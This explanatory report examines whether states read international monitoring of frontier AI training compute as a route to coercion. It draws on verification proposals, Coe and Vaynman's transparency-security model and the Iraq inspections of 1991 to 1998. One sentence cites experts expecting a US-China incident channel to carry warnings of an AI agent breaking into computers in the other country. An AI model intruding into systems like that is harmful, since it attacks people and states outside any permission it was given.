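# Do states read international monitoring of frontier AI training as a step toward coercion?

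## What monitoring of AI training involves and what counts as coercion

Most proposals to limit or slow the development of advanced AI depend on monitoring, in which one state or an international body regularly collects information about AI development in another state. Verification means using this information to judge whether the monitored state is keeping an agreement. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties do not trust each other.

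A government asked to accept such monitoring has to guess the purpose of the request. Suppose a rival asks to check what the government's biggest data centres are doing, saying it wants to verify a limit that both sides have promised to keep. That may be true, but the rival could also use a list of data centres to choose bombing targets and a reported violation to justify bombing them. A device that reports on a chip may also be able to stop it from working. The rival cannot prove that it will never use the monitoring in these ways, and its intentions may change with its next leader.

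A government's public statements are a poor guide to what it thinks. It may talk of spies and air strikes because it is cheating and wants to keep inspectors out, or it may stay silent about a fear it really has. A sincere fear can also be mistaken. So each case raises three separate questions: what the state says it fears, what it appears to believe, and whether the fear came true.

### Why a large training run is hard to hide

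A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Many thousands of specialised chips, joined by fast connections, process a huge body of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the data well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, proposes a scheme that covers only computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips for several months. Running a finished model for users (inference) takes the same kind of chip, so the presence of chips does not prove that anyone is training a model.

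Chips are harder to hide than data and algorithms, which a thief can copy onto a portable drive. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board argues for checking computing hardware because frontier AI needs a great deal of it, it is physical and countable, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The board adds that suppliers can withhold hardware, which makes it useful to a monitor and contested among states. The research group Epoch AI, in its *AI data centers* database, describes the buildings that house this hardware as warehouses that use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years.

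Lawmakers turn this into a rule with a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a training run triggers special duties. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, and California sets it at 10²⁶, according to the National Law Review. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the European threshold. It also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that have fallen well behind the frontier. But better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations, so a worrying run may fall below the threshold.

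### Three families of monitoring

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into three groups according to whose cooperation the monitor needs.

A state can monitor a rival without anyone's consent and without access to its sites, using satellites and other tools that arms controllers call national technical means. Wasil and colleagues include in this category visible and infrared images, estimates of electricity use, customs records, large payments for hardware, and whistleblowers.

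A private group can already do much of this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, cost $6.4 billion, and holds chips equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI hardware. The estimates are based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and data on chip supply. Analysts judged that one building had started operating partly from coloured smears over the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were moving, and from the cars parked in front.

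Epoch puts the site's peak speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If every chip worked on one model at 40 percent of that speed, the site would pass California's threshold in about eighteen days and match Grok 4's training compute in about three months. An outside monitor can therefore learn that Huawei has the means for a very large run, but cannot tell from the images whether the company has ever carried one out there.

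The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows roughly what satellite images can reveal. An analyst can identify the main halls, substations, generators and cooling towers, but not the chips or anything else indoors. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, capacity estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. Images are also better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that monitoring without the other side's cooperation is of limited use for checking compliance with rules about computation.

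Inspection, in which a state admits people to a site to monitor it, closes part of that gap. In a data centre, inspectors could match chips' serial numbers against a declared inventory, look for tampering, add up the computing power and read logs of the chips' activity. At an AI company, they could review code and training records and interview staff. Wasil and colleagues distinguish scheduled visits, a permanent presence on site, and "challenge" inspections, which another state can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation.

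None of this requires new technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI on its present course will probably kill everyone, says in its *Summary* of verification methods that inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as deployable now, though laborious.

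Monitoring also reveals collateral information, meaning whatever a monitor learns beyond whether the state is keeping the rule. An inspector who counts chips, for example, also learns a good deal about the site's floor plan, guards and power supply. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting access so that inspectors can rule out a forbidden training run without seeing what the chips are working on. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for states that trust no method of monitoring chips in use. They could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power is off. The inspectors would then learn very little about anyone's AI work, but the owner would lose the use of the chips.

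The remaining methods monitor training through the hardware. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known places. Because signals can't travel faster than light, an answer within ten milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, and using several servers narrows the area. Wasil and colleagues also describe chips that send an alert when somebody links too many of them together or runs a forbidden operation. Other designs add equipment without changing the chip. Baker and colleagues discuss devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. MIRI explains that large-scale training stands out in such readings because the chips have to exchange so much data.

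How much the monitor learns depends on the system's design. A crude system would reveal the location and activity of every chip. Harack and colleagues favour one that would reveal little more than whether the computation followed the rules. The monitored data centre would issue cryptographic fingerprints of its code and data. A neutral data centre, which both sides would build and guard together, would later check the originals against those fingerprints without showing the originals to either side. Nobody has built this at scale. The UN board found that experts disagreed about whether anyone could develop verification hardware that rival states could rely on. Some estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others called it impossible.

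### Three kinds of coercion

Coercion means making a state act against its will through military force, sabotage or economic denial, or by threatening them. Against an AI programme, it can also involve remote control over equipment. When a government objects to monitoring, it matters which of these it has in mind.

Military force and sabotage, together called forcible intervention, are the crudest and narrowest kind of coercion. An air strike, a cyberattack or a fault planted in the cooling system can stop a programme outright. The attacker needs neither consent from the victim nor trade with it, but does need to know where the target is.

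Economic denial means withholding chips, the machines that make them, or the use of computers abroad. The United States already does this to China. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* mentions American limits on sales of Nvidia's processors and newer restrictions on Chinese organisations that rent such processors in overseas data centres. Denial takes effect slowly because the chips a country already owns keep working.

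Whoever can remotely slow, lock or switch off chips in another country could quickly halt a training run without damaging anything, and let it resume the next day. Whether that is coercion depends on what the chips' owner agreed to. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses programmable devices that would enforce rules agreed among several states and block forbidden work. A state that has accepted both the rules and their enforcement by the devices has bound itself, much as a firm does when it signs a contract with penalties. If whoever holds the keys to the devices later used them to win a dispute over tariffs, that would be coercion, because the state did not agree to that use.

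### Three routes from monitoring to coercion

Monitoring could most obviously aid coercion by supplying targets. Someone planning an attack on a data centre would want to know which substation feeds which hall and where the backup generators stand. Analysts already mark these features when they estimate a site's capacity, so much of this information about a large civilian site is exposed before any inspector arrives. Harack and colleagues observe that a monitoring scheme does not reduce a state's security if foreign intelligence services already know everything it might reveal. The fear is better founded for sites that satellites have missed and for chips in military hands, because Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces will not want to disclose where those chips are. This is one form of the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that shows compliance can also help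 an attacker.

Monitoring can also supply a finding that justifies action, and this is partly its purpose. Harack and colleagues name the detection of violations as the first purpose of verification because enforcement depends on it, and they hold that agreements of this kind need both detection and enforcement. A government is therefore right to expect a bad report to have consequences, but it cannot know in advance whether it will face a complaint, a trade embargo or a missile strike.

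Even an honest government has some reason to worry about monitoring. It can easily show visitors a declared data centre, but proving that it has no secret one is much harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks secret data centres as the most difficult challenge for verification, so suspicion could persist after any number of clean inspections. Baker and colleagues note that a monitor could also presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as already happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A state that turns inspectors away to protect an unrelated military secret may therefore be found in violation, which its rivals could use against it.

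The third route is that monitoring installs a means of control. A chip that can recognise forbidden work needs little more to refuse it. The nearest precedent Wasil and colleagues give for self-reporting chips is a line of Nvidia graphics cards that could detect when their owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The cards then cut their own mining speed by about half. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of them. That safeguard covers only the functions everyone knows about. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, at least without destroying it, so a suspicious government could not be sure that the chip has no hidden switch.

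### The security dilemma and the escalation ladder

None of these routes requires the monitor to start with hostile plans. In a security dilemma, what one state does for its own safety makes another feel less safe. The standard account of this older idea is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Monitoring of AI sites fits the second condition well, because a state cannot tell from the ground whether a satellite is checking a limit or helping to prepare a strike. A state may ask where its rival's chips are because it fears being overtaken, and the rival may hide them because it fears a preventive attack, one meant to forestall a shift in power. Each then takes the other's caution as proof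 of bad intent. Harack and colleagues list preventive attack among the ways an AI race could end in war.

An escalation ladder is a ranked list of hostile steps that strategists expect a conflict to climb in order. The best-known one, in the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965), has 44 rungs, from a crisis that is mostly for show up to all-out nuclear war. Kahn meant the ladder as a metaphor for thinking about how much room two enemies have between a protest note and catastrophe. It is relevant to monitoring because strategists can place spying on a low rung and sabotage or bombing on higher ones. A state that knows its rival thinks this way has a reason to treat spying as a first step toward sabotage or bombing, whether or not real conflicts go up rung by rung.

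### No international regime monitors AI training yet

As of early December 2026, no state submits its training runs to international monitoring. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says neither has an enforcement or verification mechanism. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to carry warnings of accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor that.

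The closest thing to a legal duty is in the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the Act's threshold, or of learning that it will. This rule requires companies to inform a regulator but gives rival states no information. Even experts who want verification between the United States and China consider it unfinished. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes scholars from both countries, wrote in late November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that workable arrangements would need more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities.

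Evidence on how states read monitoring has to come from inspections of nuclear, chemical and missile programmes, from published doctrine on deterring rival AI projects, and from what governments said about AI in 2025 and 2026. The weapons inspections are an imperfect guide because a uranium enrichment plant makes fuel or bomb material and little else, while a large data centre may train a frontier model one month and run ordinary commercial software the next. A monitor inside a data centre would see more of a country's economy than a nuclear inspector does, and an attack on the centre would do wider damage.

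## Why information that proves compliance can also help an attacker

Governments buy many of their weapons because their rivals do, so both sides would save money by agreeing to stop, but such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because the access that would prove compliance would also show a rival how to defeat them. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they wanted. Their mathematical model of this trade-off between transparency and security identifies when a state that is willing to keep a limit will still refuse the inspectors who could confirm it.

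### The model and its two conditions

The model has two states in a dispute. One might arm, and the other might monitor it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, which could be an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to start arming. For AI, arming would mean doing a forbidden training run.

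Arming costs money and may take several rounds, but a state that succeeds can demand better terms from then on. Before it succeeds, the monitoring state may detect the effort through spies and satellites, and is more likely to if the arming state admits monitors. But admitting monitors also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Inspectors may include spies who recruit informants, help to organise a coup or pick out targets for limited strikes.

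Without a deal, the state that can arm does so and keeps monitors out. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that it does this because monitors would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which its rival already takes for granted. So a state that refuses inspection is not necessarily trying to conceal a weapons programme.

Under a deal, the state would give up arming in return for better terms in the dispute. The deal lasts only if neither side would do better by breaking it, and this gives two conditions. The transparency requirement is that the monitored state must expect to lose by cheating. In slightly simplified notation:

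δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a round that fails. The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating comes to light, through either success or detection. S is the extra value the deal creates for the two sides together, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward and withdraw as a punishment. On the right, G is how much better off the cheating state would be with its new arms than if its rival caught and punished it. The cost of arming is k, and δ discounts payoffs that arrive a round later. Closer monitoring raises τ, so no deal will hold below some minimum level of monitoring.

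The security requirement is that the monitoring state expects to lose by exploiting what it has learned. The more its monitors see, the better its attack or arms build-up would go. Monitoring therefore also has a maximum level, beyond which the monitoring state would rather use its knowledge than keep the deal. The monitored state foresees this and refuses access.

A deal with inspections is possible only if the least monitoring that would deter cheating would not also make an attack worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that this trade-off never arises when spies and satellites alone provide enough information to deter cheating, because the states can then do without inspections. They also conclude that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, even over a weapon that could quickly overturn the balance of power.

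The gap between the minimum and maximum depends on what the states want to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production takes large, slow plants, and a country has few of them. Making the weapon takes little space and can pass for the testing of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would have to visit many military bases. The gap also depends on the monitored state, because inspections are riskier for a secretive government whose armed forces own the sites than for an open society where civilian companies own them.

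### An illustration with numbers

The figures below are invented only to show how the two conditions interact. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a secret training run and lose 25 if its rival detected the run. Its expected loss is 25 times the chance of detection, so cheating is worthwhile unless that chance is at least 40 percent.

Suppose also that the deal is worth 5 to the monitoring state, and that monitoring good enough to catch 40 percent of cheating also gives that state information worth 6 in an attack. The monitoring state would then gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, so the two sides can't reach one. If a filter cuts the value of that information to 3, the monitoring state gains more by keeping the deal, and both sides can sign.

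The table extends the example by assuming that the leak grows in proportion to the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Expected loss from cheating (gain is 10) | Leak without filter (deal is worth 5) | Leak with filter (deal is worth 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | No deal, because cheating pays |
| 40% | 10 | 6 | 3 | Deal only with the filter |
| 60% | 15 | 9 | 4.5 | Deal only with the filter |
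| 80% | 20 | 12 | 6 | No deal, because attacking pays |

Without the filter, the monitored state is safe only up to a detection rate of 33 percent, which is too low to deter cheating. With the filter, any rate from 40 to about 66 percent deters cheating and keeps the state safe. The last row shows that a monitor can demand too high a detection rate even when the filter works.

A less ambitious rule could also close the gap. If a state gained only 8 by cheating, detection would need to reach only 32 percent, and the states could make a deal without any filter. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads would matter less.

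### How Coe and Vaynman tested the theory

Coe and Vaynman examined Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the two superpowers in the Cold War. In each case they asked how well officials thought they could detect cheating from outside, and how much those officials feared inspections. They judge that in Iraq's case the trade-off ruled out any deal.

Between the world wars, the same governments succeeded in limiting one kind of weapon and failed with others. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections. The British Admiralty expected to hear soon enough about any battleship under construction, and France agreed that nobody could lay a keel in secret. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. Allied inspectors had managed to monitor such production in defeated Germany,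 but Britain would not accept inspectors at home. They could have revealed that its stocks of some war materials were dangerously low, which the Admiralty thought tolerable only while other countries did not know.

These British papers are good evidence of what the government believed, because officials wrote them for the Cabinet, not the public. The papers only partly fit the model, because ministers feared losing an ally's confidence as well as helping an enemy. They worried that inspection would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which Britain had promised to defend against Germany.

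In the Cold War cases, agreement followed when one of the two conditions became easier to meet. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own factories. It later proposed inspecting a single Soviet missile factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both governments then judged the risk acceptable.

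The three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which indicates the size of the arms races but does not show that the trade-off caused all of them. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases and judged for themselves how severe officials thought the trade-off was. Their evidence is strongest where the same governments reached different results for different weapons, or changed their minds when the inspection method changed.

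### Why better sensors can make agreement harder

The 1987 sensor worked because it separated the answer the monitor needed from the secrets around it, but that is not always possible. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) gives the example of a ban on keeping a certain weapon at military bases. To let others check, a state must reveal where its bases are, which gives a future enemy a list of targets. A filter can't prevent this, because the monitor needs the same locations an attacker would want.

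Other leaks are accidental, and a well-designed instrument can prevent them. A human inspector can look at things outside the agreement, carry away dust on a shoe, and remember details they never wrote down. A fixed camera records only what it faces, at a resolution both sides can choose in advance. Vaynman uses the term "demonstrable control" for the monitor's ability to limit what a tool collects and prove to the other side that it has done so.

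A more powerful sensor can help or harm an agreement, depending on where it operates. States already use satellites to spy on one another, so using the same pictures to check compliance with a limit creates no new danger. A drone that a country allows into its airspace is more worrying, because it could stray from the agreed route and its owner might have to reveal secret technology to prove that it had not.

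Vaynman expects the use of AI for monitoring to make agreements less likely overall. AI helps analysts find violations in satellite images, but it also lets them combine pieces of information that would once have been harmless, so the monitored state can no longer tell which pieces it needs to protect. The monitoring state will also be reluctant to let others inspect its software, because its armed forces may use the same software. Vaynman suggests that rivals build such tools together, so that both know what the tools can do. Otherwise, cameras and human observers may remain the standard means of monitoring because everyone understands how much they can reveal.

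No filter can stop monitoring from revealing where a data centre is, but the locations of very large ones, such as Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, have largely been exposed already. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site can be detected once it has about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, roughly an eighth of the Huawei site. The location of a smaller site may still be worth keeping secret. The estimate comes from a single study, and researchers know little about how well an owner could deliberately hide a site.

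### Where AI data centres stand on two scales

Filtering is much harder for some technologies than for others. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers, Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe consider two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, and integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. In the earlier model's terms, low distinguishability raises the minimum level of monitoring because inspectors must look more closely, and high integration lowers the maximum because each inspection reveals more about the rest of the armed forces and economy.

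Missiles in fixed silos are easy to recognise and stand apart from civilian life. A uranium enrichment plant is harder to judge, since it can make fuel or bomb material, but its inspectors learn little about the rest of the country's forces. Biotechnology facilities are hard to judge and also hard to inspect without exposing unrelated secrets. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

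Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the worst position on both scales, which they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, is less pessimistic about the computing behind frontier models because a large cluster of chips is hard to hide. He places that computing between silo missiles and biotechnology.

The two judgments differ partly because Vaynman and Volpe are mainly interested in AI inside weapons, where a monitor would have to work out what the software is for. A cap on training compute applies to civilian and military runs alike, so the monitor has to measure a run's size but not determine its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could in theory have made tank limits easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, if their civilian economies could have borne the cost. A cap on all large training runs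 makes checking easier in the same way, but it also restricts civilian developers.

AI data centres fall near the middle of the first scale, because outsiders can find a large one but need information from inside to tell training from inference. They are close to the biotechnology end of the second scale, because one cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. According to Daley, a monitor checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

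To make military uses of AI easier to recognise, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry watermarks, use distinct hardware or follow special safety procedures. This could help with monitoring finished weapons. It would help less with monitoring training, because a developer can train a general model before anyone has decided whether its use will be military or civilian.

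### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse in AI. He examines a pact between the United States and China that requires notice of large training runs but does not limit them. Even under this pact, a government would have reason to fear what its rival could infer. A series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might show how reliable the country's computers are. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better software.

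The government therefore restricts what monitors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is keeping the agreement. Politicians and officials in the other country who must approve the agreement cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the original fear of spying. Better analysis software does not solve this problem, because it helps monitors uncover secrets as well as find violations.

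The political part of this loop has a precedent in the debate over a nuclear test ban. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, recalls the argument that a country could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a huge cavity. The method was real, but nobody could be sure how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Daley expects similar disputes over how small a secret training run monitors must be able to detect.

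In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Daley argues that the minimum and maximum levels of monitoring keep changing after the states sign. New ways to hide a training run or split it among several sites raise the minimum, and better analysis of the same data lowers the maximum. In the illustration above, software that raised the value of the filtered leak from 3 to 6 would end the deal at a detection rate of 40 percent, even though the monitors had collected no new data.

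### Where the loop could stop

No state has tried such an agreement for AI, so the loop is a prediction. It could stop at any step. Fear might not reduce access, reduced access might not leave serious doubt, or doubt might not produce new demands.

A state that fears attack need not restrict a monitor's access if the monitor learns little beyond whether the state is complying. Daley calls this filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the monitored state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one attempt at this, in which the monitor stores timestamped cryptographic fingerprints of all data that enter and leave a data centre. If the monitor later asks, the operator must show that its declared work matches the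 fingerprints. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya sketches a system that rival states could add to existing data centres, and invites specialists to find its mistakes.

These designs are at an early stage, and even a list of times might show when a laboratory is busy. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a filter would work against a determined state. A filter on the official channel also can't stop intelligence agencies from combining the information it lets through with what they learn elsewhere.

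Reduced access need not leave serious doubt if outside evidence can supply the missing information. This is most plausible for very large runs and least plausible for secret data centres, because a state cannot easily prove that it has none. States could reduce the remaining doubt by choosing a rule that gives small violations little advantage, as in the illustration where cheating gained 8 instead of 10.

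The link between doubt and new demands is political, and it may be the easiest to break. In 1963 Washington and Moscow disagreed over how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed, and Daley observes that neither side's number came from the science. Governments can decide in advance how much doubt they will accept. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) similarly concludes from nuclear arms control that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. American officials accepted the 1987 missile treaty, for example, even though they knew the Soviet Union would be able to hide some violations.

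That treaty also suggests that reciprocal inspection can limit the loop. The United States reduced its demands after considering what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories. A pact between the United States and China would give both states the same reason to limit their demands, because both have laboratories to protect. A state that inspects others without admitting inspectors itself has no such reason.

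Daley's proposals, which include joint testing of what monitoring systems detect and leak, are meant to slow the loop. He does not claim that it can be broken completely.

### What the model leaves out

Coe and Vaynman focus on the danger that a monitor will learn too much, but a government may also fear being falsely accused. In their model, monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. They acknowledge in a footnote that false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, because a state could keep every promise and still be punished. This matters for AI because a large inference job uses the same chips as training and could be mistaken for it. A filter could make the problem worse, since a wrongly accused government might have to reveal what the filter had concealed to clear its name.

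The consequences of a report are also uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection and leaves open what should follow. The model includes a response, but it treats air strikes, sanctions and an arms build-up as equivalent because all are costly ways to preserve power. These responses affect the targeted state differently and require different information. Someone planning air strikes wants to know where the power supply is, while an official enforcing export controls wants to know which chips are running short. A filter that hides the floor plan but reports the chip inventory protects against the use of force but may help other states restrict the supply of chips.

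The model also assumes that both governments know how much an inspection would expose. But the monitoring state may not know what the other side fears, and may take a refusal as proof of guilt. The model further assumes that the monitoring state can make restraint worthwhile by conceding on other issues. Daley doubts that this would work with a country that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, since even a warning to its rivals could prevent that.

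Finally, a government may believe that its rival will keep up the pressure whatever the inspectors find. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that promised rewards can be as hard to believe as threats, because a state can later abandon an agreement or cut off trade. He cites the political scientist Reid Pauly's work on the "assurance dilemma," the problem that a threat works only if its target believes it can avoid punishment by complying. A state that expects sanctions to stay in place even after a clean report gains nothing from proving its innocence, so even a perfect filter would not give it a reason to let inspectors in.

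## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: inspections followed by bombing and invasion

By the mid-1990s, Iraq's leaders had come to believe that no inspection report would get sanctions lifted. UN inspectors worked in the country for more than seven years before the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998. A new team arrived in November 2002, and an American-led invasion followed four months later. The invaders captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, so historians can compare what Iraq's government said in public with what its leaders said in private.

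### The terms of the cease-fire

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. In April 1991 the UN Security Council passed *Resolution 687*, which required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify the destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, oversaw the dismantling of Iraq's nuclear programme.

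Coe and Vaynman model a deal that both sides prefer to no deal. Iraq, by contrast, accepted inspectors after losing a war, on terms that included coercion. Trade sanctions, a form of economic denial, would last until Iraq had disarmed. Before the war, the country had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals. The Arms Control Association notes that the resolution setting these terms also implied a threat of force and put the burden of proof on Iraq. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on the captured recordings, a breach would have voided the cease-fire and restored the state of war. Iraqi officials therefore knew from the start that a bad report could bring punishment, but they did not know whether a good report would get the sanctions lifted.

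Inspectors could enter any site, declared or not, without notice, and could copy documents, take samples, question staff and install cameras. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reported that more than 7,000 people had served UNSCOM over the years. UNSCOM (1998) reported that by March 1998 it had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and Iraq's main biological weapons plant. It had also uncovered an undeclared biological weapons programme and undeclared work on the nerve agent VX. These results are evidence against the view that the inspections were merely a cover for espionage.

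### Weapons that Iraq destroyed in secret

In 1991 Iraq declared 48 usable missiles and kept back another 85, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), and it declared no biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted holding weapons back but said it had secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991. This was largely true. In a review after the 2003 invasion, which *Sanctions with Inspectors* quotes, the CIA concluded that Iraq had destroyed or dismantled most of the undeclared items in 1991, along with the records that could have proved their destruction.

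A state that destroys weapons without witnesses cannot easily show that none are left. *Letter dated 27 January 1999*, an UNSCOM report circulated by the United Nations, set out what inspectors still could not confirm. Iraq claimed to have destroyed more than 500 tonnes of missile propellant but supplied no inventory. It also said that it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas and that the gas would have decayed. But inspectors found a dozen mustard shells at an old storage site, and the gas in them was still at least 94 percent pure. In July 1998 inspectors found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not return it.

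Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes how Iraq had trapped itself. Each new admission made the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam also had trouble controlling his officials, who feared that disclosing information would anger him even when he had authorised it.

In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. He told UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center announcement of a seminar on Braut-Hegghammer's research, Saddam then ordered his officials to cooperate fully. The officials packed hidden documents into a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there, which let the government blame Kamil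 for the concealment.

The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. But at the time, it led UNSCOM to realise that Iraq had misled it for four years, revise its earlier favourable conclusions, and begin investigating how the government had hidden so much.

### The palaces and the men who guarded them

The new investigation led to the people closest to Saddam. Coe and Vaynman explain that the Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons programmes, was also responsible for his personal safety. He lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and an inspector who learned the layout of a palace, or where the bodyguards slept, would have the information a coup plotter needed.

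Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 war, records more than 170 site inspections by visiting teams and more than 700 by resident monitors between April and early October 1997, most of them without hindrance. One would expect this pattern from a ruler protecting himself, but a ruler whose bodyguards were hiding weapons would have behaved in much the same way. UNSCOM could not tell the two apart from outside, and senior American officials generally took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons.

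### The strikes of December 1998

By then the United States had made it public that its aims went beyond disarmament. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and spoke of a "successor regime". In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made the overthrow of Saddam's government official policy.

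Iraq suspended inspections in August 1998, and on 31 October it blocked routine monitoring as well. It backed down on 14 November, just in time to avert an attack, and inspectors resumed work four days later. On 15 December the IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated enough for it to do its job, while UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had not cooperated fully. But according to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*, the United States and Britain had already given the order to attack on 13 December, expecting a negative report.

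Iraq stopped the inspectors' work in the autumn, and both inspectorates withdrew their staff in December, immediately before the bombing. The bombing lasted 70 hours and involved about 415 cruise missiles and 650 aircraft sorties. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return. *Sanctions with Inspectors* describes Iraq as having kicked the inspectors out, which is inexact because their own organisations withdrew them.

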